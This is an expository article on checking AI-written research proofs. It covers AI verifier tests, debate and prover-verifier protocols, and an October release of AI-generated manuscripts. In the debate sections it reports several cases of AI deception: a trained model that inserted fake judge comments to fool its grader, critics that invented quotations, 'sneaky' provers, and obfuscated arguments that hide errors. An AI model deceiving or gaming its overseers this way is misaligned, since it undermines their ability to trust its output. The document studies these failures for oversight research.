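Extra runs helped little. Pseudo-formalization's recall rose from 0.66 to 0.71, and the ordinary judge's barely changed. If the judge's runs had been independent, a second one would have raised its recall from 0.54 to about 0.79. So the judge must have missed mostly the same errors each time, much as a group of generalists would miss errors that none of them knows enough to see.

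The choice of solutions also affects the results. Barkallah and colleagues left out one of the four AI systems because its proofs had so many errors. They kept the other solutions only if the referees agreed that the proof was seriously flawed or agreed that it was essentially flawless. This makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves out the solutions that needed minor revisions, where a verifier has to tell a harmless gap from a serious one. The remaining set also has only three correct proofs, which is too few to measure how often the verifier objects to good work.

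The labels are complete only if the referees found every error. If the verifier had found an error they all missed, it would have counted as a false alarm. So this test can show how many of the errors found by specialists an AI verifier also finds, but not whether it finds errors that specialists miss. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which of the verifier's objections matched it.

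### Refusing to fill gaps

The strict checker in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, by Yifeng Sun, starts by marking every step of a proof as open. To verify a step, it writes out the details and lists separately what comes from the proof, what comes from outside sources and what is routine. Every outside result needs an exact statement and either a proof or a precise source. The checker can call a step flawed only if it identifies a specific false statement or invalid inference, and it must then re-examine the objection. It rejects the proof if the objection still holds, or if five rounds in a row bring no progress.

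Sun tested this on 21 answers to the February First Proof questions, 11 valid and 10 invalid. The averages over three trials were:

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Strict checker | 8 | 10 | 18 |

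The plain judges already caught about eight of the ten invalid proofs. All three simpler verifiers repeatedly accepted Aletheia's proof for problem 7, which contains the error about the Euler characteristic. The proof states a general rule that if one space covers another *k* times, its Euler characteristic is *k* times as large. It claims this even for a class of infinite shapes, under technical conditions that sound sufficient. Because the strict checker had to find support for the rule in exactly this form, it rejected the proof.

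But the strict checker also rejected three valid proofs because it didn't account for assumptions that people in the field take for granted. It rejected another answer to problem 7 because the groups might not be linear (that is, groups of matrices), though specialists in the area assume they are. It rejected both answers to problem 10 because a matrix could have zeros on its diagonal, which would make a division impossible, though in practice the matrices used there don't. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that models working near the limit of their competence may reject sound arguments as well as miss flaws.

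Overall, the strict checker only tied with reading one sentence at a time. It caught every invalid proof, but there were only ten, and the sentence-by-sentence reader caught nine. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun asked it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini's training included online discussions of First Proof. Gemini may also just have been a better verifier, and a test on public problems can't distinguish between these explanations.

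### Smaller models and narrower questions

Naik and colleagues compared two leading models with four smaller open models on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. It ranged from 76.6% for the weakest small model, Qwen3.5-35B, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models wrongly rejected correct proofs about as often as the leading ones. Their main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, and they changed their verdicts more often when asked again.

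More specific instructions made a large difference. Naik and colleagues used an AI agent to develop 12 sets of instructions, each with a different approach, such as testing every lemma for counterexamples or looking for conclusions that don't follow. Across the 12 sets, the open model GPT-OSS-120B found 137 of 140 errors at least once, compared with 108 using the strictest set alone. One set makes use of the model's tendency to fill gaps by telling it to repair the proof, then reject it if it needed repairs.

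These instructions also led the model to reject up to 37% of correct proofs, so the final system uses a different mix of 12 readings and accepts a proof if at least eight result in approval. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about as good as the leading models. So for olympiad proofs, the small models mostly needed better instructions. But those proofs rely on standard results that would have appeared many times in any of the models' training data. Better instructions won't help a model that has never learned the conditions of a specialist theorem, unless they tell it to consult the source.

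### When the prover and the verifier share a false belief

Language models learn mathematics from many of the same books, papers and web pages. The exact conditions of a calculus theorem appear in thousands of textbooks, but those of a theorem from a specialist paper may appear in only a few places. A model that has learned those conditions incorrectly may make the same mistake whether it is writing a proof or checking one.

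This may have happened on problem 3 of First Proof's June test. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness, which relied mainly on the same model, wrongly cited nearly the same two lemmas. If either system had checked the other's proof, it might well have recognized the lemmas and approved them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether a verifier shares the prover's false beliefs. Suppose that half of the lemmas a prover cites from memory are false as stated, and that a verifier accepts 95% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. A lemma it accepts is then true with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. Now suppose that the verifier shares the prover's false belief about 80% of the false lemmas and accepts all of those, along with 10% of the rest. It then accepts 82% of the false lemmas, and the probability falls to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.82), or about 54%. The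 verifier still accepts 95% of the true lemmas, but its approval now raises the probability that a lemma is true only from 50% to about 54%.

The evidence on how often AI verifiers miss subtle errors is mixed. An, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *QED* that their early verifiers often missed subtle flaws in proofs written by the same model, even in a separate conversation. Their finished system, also called QED, gives only the problem and the proof to the verifier, which checks the problem statement word by word, then the citations and the structure of the argument, then the individual steps. In runs where GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidates, and the experts who had contributed the problems accepted all 17.

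This is encouraging, because QED keeps revising a proof until the verifier accepts it, which could easily have favoured errors the verifier can't detect. But with only 17 proofs, there would still be a 5% chance of finding no flawed ones even if 16% of accepted proofs were flawed (0.84¹⁷). The proofs also aren't independent, since QED solved only five of the 18 research projects. Nobody reports how many of the 197 rejected candidates were correct.

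### Using different models

One way to catch errors is to have a different company's model check the proof. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) ran a proof-writing system on an open problem about error-correcting codes, which is to find the largest share of a two-way conversation that an adversary can erase while the receiver still recovers the message. A proof needed approval from all three verifiers: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

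Gemini approved three attempts that claimed to solve the problem but that GPT-5.4 rejected. With Gemini as the only verifier, the system would have announced a solution three times. Gemini had also written 10 of the 12 attempts that reached the verifiers, so at least one of these three was its own. But no expert has judged the three proofs, and the experiment doesn't show whether using a different model helps more than a second reading by the same model.

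No attempt passed all three verifiers. In 10 of the 12 cases, none could have, because the Claude verifier returned an error or an answer that the software couldn't read, and the software recorded this as a rejection. To the operators, the system appeared to be rejecting bad proofs, but in those cases it would have rejected a correct proof too. Rejecting by default is a sensible precaution, but the system should have reported verifier failures separately.

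The system also saved useful statements from its verifiers' reviews as lemmas for later attempts. Of the 93 lemmas, 24 came from critiques of rejected proofs, and some had lost their context. A calculation meant to show that a proof was wrong could then look like an established fact.

In larger comparisons, different AI graders often accept similar numbers of proofs. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.5 grade AI-written proofs of 398 theorems in computer science, then had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the same proofs. For eight model configurations, the number of theorems with an accepted proof changed by at most six. For two of the four more elaborate proof-writing methods, it fell by 12, from 96 to 84 for one and from 84 to 72 for the other.

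*BrokenMath* (2025), which tests whether models will "prove" false theorems, also found that judge models from two companies gave nearly identical scores. Neither judge, then, probably strongly favoured its own company's models. But judges can give similar totals while disagreeing about individual proofs, and two models that make the same mistake would also agree. For this reason, *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) argues that verification has to come from something "the prover cannot satisfy by agreement", such as the kernel of a proof assistant.

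### Looking up the source

For a written proof, the closest substitute is often the cited paper. An and colleagues report that without a dedicated check, a high percentage of the citations in research-level proofs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had something wrong with them. For each citation, QED's verifier checks that:

- the link works;
- the title and authors match;
- the statement appears where the proof says it does;
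- the wording is the same as in the source;
- the proof meets all the conditions of the cited result.

Many of the June errors should fail one of these checks. The invented Proposition 9.1 in ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 4 fails the third check. The model's solution to problem 5 fails the fourth, because the theorem in the source holds only "almost everywhere". Pseudo-formalization alone might have missed this error. If the rewritten block had copied the proof's version of the theorem as a premise, it would have passed, because the conclusion follows from that premise.

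Yang and colleagues also compare cited statements with their sources before the proof goes to three GPT-5.5 graders, two of which have to accept it. One of the researchers read ten accepted proofs and found all of them correct. This result doesn't show how much the citation check helped, and ten proofs are too few to rule out an error rate of one in four.

A model that searches for support may also find unreliable sources. In one trial of QED without the citation check, a key step relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished research notes. Sun instructs the checker not to accept randomly retrieved papers just to make a proof work. A citation can pass all five of QED's checks even if specialists know the published theorem is false.

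## Can debate between AI systems let a non-specialist judge a proof?

When an AI verifier reports an error in a proof, someone still has to decide whether the report is right. In a debate, a second AI system defends the proof, and the two argue until their disagreement is narrow enough for a non-specialist to judge. This could work well for errors that are hard to find but easy to confirm. It fails when the verifier can't find the faulty step. So far, researchers have tested it only on material much easier than research mathematics.

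### How a debate narrows a dispute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through debate on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the assumption that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

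One example is counting primes, shown here with small numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. To defend the claim, she has to give a count for each half of the range. She might correctly say 15 for the numbers up to 50, but then she has to say 11 for the rest, where there are only 10. Bob disputes the second half, and Alice has to split it again. After at most seven splits, they disagree about a single number, such as 91. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and that 91 is 7 × 13.

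Narrowing a 1,000-step proof to a single step by repeated halving would take about ten splits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The judge reads only that step and relies on the critic to have chosen the weakest one.

### A flawed proof in a debate

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failed solution to First Proof's problem 5, which cited an "almost everywhere" theorem as if it held everywhere, is a good test case. A debate about it might go like this:

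1. The critic accepts the proof that an invariant measure exists, but disputes the proof that there is only one.
2. The defender says that uniqueness follows from two facts: the measure is ergodic, and absolute continuity holds from every starting state. The critic disputes the second.
3. The defender says that the second fact is a published theorem and gives its number.
4. The critic says that the theorem covers only almost every starting state.
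5. The judge opens the cited paper and reads the theorem.

A generalist can do the last step without knowing anything about random processes. If the defender replies that a few exceptional states don't matter, the critic could answer with the two-state process that never moves, which a generalist can also check.

The debate has to be about whether the proof works, because the theorem is true. A critic who had to argue that there is more than one invariant measure would have been defending a false claim, and might have lost even though the proof was flawed.

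Some disputes don't end in such a simple question. Experts disagreed about Aletheia's proof for problem 8, mainly over how much detail one step needed. The dispute over the abc conjecture narrowed to a single corollary, but most mathematicians still couldn't judge it.

### When the critic can't find the bad step

To win the argument about primes, Bob has to know which half contains the error, so he has to be able to count the primes himself. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle a very large class of questions this way, but their result assumes that the debaters have no such limit.

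Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe what can go wrong without that assumption. They ran debates between people about physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but could say only that each step had a small chance of being the bad one. They call this the obfuscated argument problem.

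Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is very hard to factor. A standard test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal any factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but a critic who could reliably identify a false one would be close to factoring the number.

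Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for hiding an error in pure logic. To argue for a false statement F, the dishonest debater picks another statement A, which is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true, because F is false. Without knowing which is false, the debater can defend each claim in the same way with a new statement. Each round doubles the number of claims, but only one of them is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and anyone who picks one at random will almost certainly pick a true one.

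One bad step is enough to make a proof fail, and random checks will probably miss it. If a proof has 1,000 steps and one is bad, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the judge would have to check 950. If 100 of the steps were bad, checking 50 would give a more than 99% chance of finding at least one.

An honest defender with a long, correct proof can also struggle to convince the judge. The critic can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the judge will see a complicated argument in which every step checked so far was fine, much as in the dishonest case.

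A critic can sometimes refute a proof without identifying the bad step by giving a counterexample to the theorem. This works if the judge can check the counterexample. Even then, the counterexample may not persuade the other side, as happened with Simpson's objection to Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem.

### Proofs that a few random checks can test

Random checks work far better on a probabilistically checkable proof, which is a proof rewritten in a special code. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) summarizes the main theorem, from the 1990s: for any problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently, a solution can be encoded so that reading three randomly chosen bits gives a meaningful test of it.

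The code spreads errors out. For example, it can replace a string of bits with a table that records, for every set of positions in the string, whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. A string of three bits has eight such sets. Changing one bit of the string changes exactly half of the table's entries, because half of the sets contain that bit's position.

A cheat could change only a few entries in the table. To guard against this, the checker picks two sets at random and reads their entries, along with the entry for the set of positions that belong to exactly one of them. The third entry should be "even" if the first two agree and "odd" if they differ. This test reads only three bits, and a table that is far from any genuine one will often fail it. Real constructions also have to encode the rules of proof, and they use much shorter codes than this one.

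Suppose each check exposes a false proof 10% of the time. Fifty independent checks would then expose it with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%, compared with 5% for the ordinary proof.

The encoding requires an exact rule that a computer can apply to decide whether a step is valid. Formal proofs have such a rule, but a step in a written proof is valid if a competent reader would accept it, and nobody can write that standard down as a short program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem is false in general for computations that consult a "black box" such as human judgement.

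So somebody has to produce a formal proof first, and once it exists, Lean's kernel can check every step. The encoding might save computing time on an enormous proof, but a specialist would still have just as much to read.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose doubly-efficient debate. In the version closest to proof checking, the defender writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The critic predicts what a careful person would say about each step and points to one that the person would reject. The human judge then looks at that step.

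Debate can catch one bad step in 1,000 because the critic can check every step and the person has to check only one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. The honest side also needs only a realistic amount of computing, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing. They extended the result to human judgements that vary at random, and formalized that theorem in Lean.

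The main assumption is that the debaters can write out the full argument in a form people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the argument may be far too long to write out this way, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. Proofs have the same problem on a smaller scale. Thurston needed much longer to explain some of his work to analysts than to topologists, so a proof written for generalists could be many times longer than one written for specialists. A proof in that much detail would also be easier to translate into Lean, which might make the debate unnecessary.

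The method also needs a judge who can assess a single step correctly after thinking it over. If a generalist would still accept the move from "almost every" to "every", the critic gains nothing by pointing it out.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a method that tries to avoid writing everything out. One system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. A human judges the last round.

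Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. In a simplified version of the scoring, the prover gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average this comes to

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0,

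so the obfuscated argument earns nothing. The general theorem is that an honest estimator can hold any dishonest prover to a small gain on average, with computing power comparable to the prover's.

But the estimator can give the same probabilities to a correct argument. Every subclaim is then true, so the honest prover gains 0.1 each time, a small reward for being completely right. The theory therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

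If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A proof that needs all ten of its lemmas has a ρ of 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to a 10% risk for the theorem. This is the highest ρ that an argument with ten subclaims can have.

Ordinary proofs are therefore a poor fit for this method. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, with each claim splitting into ten subclaims over three levels. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a score of only 1/ρ⁴, or 1/10,000, and the bound on the estimator's computing scales with the square of 10,000. The method should save computing over checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. The protocol rejects any argument that isn't stable enough, which is safe but means that a mathematician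 can have a correct proof rejected.

An early preprint of the theory contained a subtle error. It defined stability with the wrong kind of probability, which made its main theorem incorrect. Three researchers, who are now co-authors, found and fixed the mistake.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first full test of the protocol with language models, using long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report that the protocol failed even though they had matched the rewards to the theory.

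### Tests with human judges

Before 2025, experiments on debate mostly used reading comprehension questions about a story that the debaters could see and the judge couldn't. In several of these tests, judges did better with a debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the advantage shrank when the judge could see the story too. Some of the benefit therefore came from the debaters quoting evidence the judge didn't have. The reader of a proof can see the whole argument, but may not have the cited papers or know where to look in them.

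*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Rein in which people with no coding experience judged debates about code. This is the closest experiment to a generalist judging a specialist's work, and its results were mostly negative.

Later tests with people are more encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after debate than after consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people, on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics such as mirror life. Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. But there were only two possible answers, so guessing would have given 50%.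 Groups with weighted votes reached 65.3%.

The style of the arguments also affects the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The estimate for jargon alone was 7.2 points, but too few people saw it for the effect to be certain. In a debate about a proof, much of the jargon is necessary, so a generalist can't simply discount it.

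### Tests with AI judges on mathematics

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on competition-style problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that pretended to come from the judge, and its accuracy eventually fell. Adding a critic kept accuracy up for much longer and raised its peak from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the known answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the known answers.

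In early trials the critics won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited them to 150 words. They acknowledge that this limit can leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic often made up quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed.

Kenton and colleagues also scored only the final answer. A solution with a fatal error but the right answer counted as correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate exposes bad proofs.

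Elasky and colleagues tested debate without training, using a critic that was free to agree with the solution. On code and logic puzzles, debate beat consultancy for three of five model pairs. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarizing them. A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds results for mathematics. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

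| Debater and judge | Solution alone | Solution and its author's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Hearing an author defend a solution made all three judges worse. Full debate beat this one-sided defence every time, but it beat reading the solution alone for only one of the three pairs. A single critique beat full debate for two of them. An overseer with limited time might therefore do best to read the proof and one critique, and check the critique against the source.

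The judges relied heavily on the critic. For the strongest Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Harder problems probably account for some of this difference, because they mislead both models.

The research group Arcadia Alignment used a weak judge's scores to select among many candidate solutions to problems, some of them from miniF2F, a set of competition problems stated in Lean. Adding a critic helped avoid selecting wrong solutions that the judge rated highly, but letting the solution's author reply to the critic made the results on the Lean problems worse. The experiment had only 28 questions across three subjects, so it is weak evidence about mathematics.

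### Training models to write checkable solutions

Prover-verifier games have a similar aim to debate, but the judge sees only one solution at a time. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used school-level word problems with known answers. They trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, then trained a larger model to play two roles. The larger model was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and wrong solutions in the "sneaky" role. They then trained the verifier again on the new solutions and repeated the process.

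As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones, whose errors grew subtler. The improvement occurred even though the training had used only an AI verifier. The helpful model also solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer, a drop that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid this drop by keeping the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer.

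A clearer proof would help a generalist see what each step relies on, but they wouldn't learn from it that a cited theorem has a condition the proof left out.

None of these experiments used errors that only specialists can see. The refereed First Proof solutions that Barkallah and colleagues used to test AI verifiers would be suitable material. One could show these solutions to mathematicians from other fields, with and without a debate, and compare their verdicts. The experiment would need more correct proofs than that set contains, to measure how often a critic persuades people to reject a correct proof.

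## How can the few people able to judge a proof be found and used well?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, produced by a model it had not made public. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42% came with complete Lean proofs. The rest needed human readers, and some may have only a handful of qualified readers in the world.

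### The October release and its corrections

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a single sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. One of the three concerned Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces, a well-known test case for the Hodge conjecture.

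A sign can matter this much because it can determine whether an object exists. For example, x² = 4 has real solutions and x² = −4 has none. If one paper wrongly proves that a certain x exists and two others build on it, all three fail, even if the other two make no mistakes in their own reasoning.

OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each of the three withdrawn papers and revised 14 other manuscripts, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and fixed an outdated citation. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but the share with errors could be much higher because mathematicians had only had three days to read the manuscripts.

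OpenAI had taken advice on how to publish the results. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, consists of nine unpaid mathematicians. The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. A week before the release, it published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026).

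AGMAI asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. If they have results anyway, a mathematician who fully understands a proof should submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. For a proof that nobody understands yet, the company should:

- put the paper in a repository that no AI company controls and that records every change;
- publish the name of the model, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost;
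- formalize the proof as far as possible, and state clearly how far that is;
- explain how it chose the problem and how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve;
- help pay for the work of understanding the result.

OpenAI followed some of this advice. It used its own GitHub repository, but *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every earlier version of a paper will stay public there. OpenAI also gave the average computing time, about three hours per result, and promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes. By Leech and colleagues' count, it published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

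The company also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, which helps readers decide how suspicious to be of the released results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model can solve 340 of them and that 1% of its flawed attempts on the other 3,660 pass the company's checks. Then about 37 of 377 released results are flawed, or one in ten. If the company had tried only 700 problems, including the same 340, about four flawed results would pass at the same 1% rate, or about one in a hundred of those released.

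### How much reading is there?

First Proof's June test gives a rough idea of how long expert reading takes. Thirty referees spent two days on 39 solutions, or about 1.5 referee-days per solution. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 referee-days, or five years for one person working 220 days a year. This is somewhat more than the estimate from ordinary refereeing times, partly because First Proof sent each solution to two or three referees.

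People would also need much longer to read the results than the model needed to produce them. An average result in the October release comes with about two manuscripts, so at the June rate, reading it would take 24 hours of expert time, compared with the three hours of computing needed to produce it.

The estimate is probably too low for the longest papers. The June problems had known proofs of at most eight pages, while one October paper is 199 pages long. If reading time grows in proportion to length, that paper alone would take about 38 referee-days. Open problems also have no earlier proof to compare with the new one. But many of the manuscripts are closely related, and a specialist who has read one paper on a problem can probably read the next one faster.

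A Lean proof can remove most of the specialists' work. The 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and the same for a larger family of functions. (The Riemann hypothesis is the stronger statement that all the zeta function's nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2.) Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. For some other results, the Lean code doesn't cover the paper's main theorem, so specialists still have to read the written proof.

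For mathematicians as a whole, 1,100 days is not much, since 1,000 of them could share the work at about a day each. But they can't divide it equally. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the website of the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, lists 73 of the papers under theoretical computer science. Reading these would take about 110 referee-days, which a large field can manage. However, one of the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed thought that only about five people can follow all the details of some papers. If five people shared 38 days of reading, each would spend a week and a half on a single manuscript.

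### Finding a qualified reader

A journal editor can often start by asking the author to suggest referees. This is harder with the October manuscripts because, as Friedman points out in Proofs and Prompts, they list the author only as "OpenAI".

The next best way to find a reviewer may be to use the list of references. Someone who wrote a paper cited at the hardest step of a proof will probably know whether the paper supports that step. In the June test, for example, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a nonexistent proposition from one of Larry Guth's papers, which Guth could have rejected in a moment. This method fails if the AI system has cited the wrong literature altogether. AGMAI wants companies to search for earlier papers with related ideas and cite them to give credit. Better references would also help editors find reviewers.

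Editors also rely on people they know, who recommend other people. That works reasonably well for one paper at a time. When dozens of papers in the same field appear on one day, every editor is likely to think of the same few names.

On problem sites, specialists instead come to the problems that interest them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs erdosproblems.com, which lists more than 1,000 problems posed by Paul Erdős, with references and space for comments. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers quickly backed down after criticism. Bloom explained that GPT-5 had found existing papers he didn't know about, and that "open" on his site meant only that he wasn't aware of a solution.

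So the person who kept the list could correct the claim almost immediately, although even he hadn't known about the papers. But a site like this helps less with a little-known technical lemma, even if several famous results depend on it.

A simple index can help too. The *OpenAI Math Collection* groups the papers by problem and marks the groups that have Lean code, so a specialist in graph colouring can find the relevant unformalized papers in a few minutes without looking through all 722.

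OpenAI tried a different approach for three more results, which it announced on 26 October. One was a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slow any algorithm for certain logic problems must be. Before the announcement, the company had handed the work to expert "shepherds", according to Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*. At computer science conferences, a shepherd is a reviewer who guides a paper through its final revisions. This gives each result a qualified reader from the start. Doing the same for 372 problems would be much harder, though, and a company that chooses its own shepherds may choose sympathetic ones.

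### Matching by computer

Large computer science conferences receive thousands of papers at once, so they use software to match papers with reviewers. The software first scores how close each submission is to each reviewer's own papers. A classic method counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. If a word appears *f* times in a text, and *n* of the *N* texts in the collection contain it, its weight in that text is

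*f* × log(*N*/*n*).

Words that appear in fewer texts get more weight, so "matroid" counts for a lot and "the", which appears in every text, counts for nothing. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' lists of weights, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if the texts have no weighted words in common. Newer methods use neural networks that can recognize related papers even when the wording differs.

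The software then assigns the papers. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the score of reviewer *j* for proof *i*, and let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if reviewer *j* receives proof *i* and 0 otherwise. A standard method chooses the assignment that maximizes the total score

∑ *s*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ,

subject to limits. Each proof must get a fixed number of reviewers, no reviewer may get more than a maximum number of proofs, and *x*ᵢⱼ must be 0 if there is a conflict of interest.

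Here is an example with two reviewers who can each read one proof:

| Reviewer | Score for proof 1 | Score for proof 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 0.7 | 0.1 |

An editor who starts with proof 1 would give it to Anna, the best reader for it. That leaves Ben with proof 2, for a total of 1.0. Giving proof 1 to Ben and proof 2 to Anna raises the total to 1.5, and both proofs get a suitable reader.

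Maximizing the total can also assign a proof to someone poorly suited to check it. If the 0.8 and 0.7 in the table were 0.5 and 0.4, the software would give proof 1 to Anna and proof 2 to Ben, because 0.9 + 0.1 is more than 0.5 + 0.4. Some methods therefore maximize the lowest score instead. This seems better for checking proofs, since a reader who can't follow a proof at all is unlikely to find a subtle error in it.

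Stelmakh, Wieting, Neubig and Shah (2023), in *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, tested how accurate the scores are. They collected 477 ratings from 58 researchers, who rated their own expertise on papers they had read. When the software ranked two papers by a researcher's expertise, it got the order wrong 12–30% of the time in easy cases and 36–43% of the time in hard ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A word-counting method that used the full text of the papers did about as well as the best neural method, which used only titles and abstracts.

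The hard cases matter most for AI-written proofs, because choosing a reviewer often means working out which of several people in neighbouring areas knows a particular technique. The study also measured how well the software predicts expertise, but not how many errors the chosen reviewers find.

Mathematics may be especially difficult for software that matches reviewers to papers by vocabulary. The word "normal" means unrelated things when it describes a subgroup, a probability distribution or an operator. The hardest step of a proof can also come from a different field than the paper's title suggests. It might therefore be better to find reviewers for each main lemma separately, using the full text and the papers that the lemma cites.

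### Pay, credit and conflicts of interest

Mathematics journals don't usually pay referees. At an assumed rate of 1,000 dollars a day, 1,100 days of reading would cost 1.1 million dollars. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing cost 100 to 1,000 dollars per result, or at most about 370,000 dollars for all 372 problems. A company that can build such a model could probably afford to pay the readers too. But if a field has only five specialists, paying more won't quickly increase their number.

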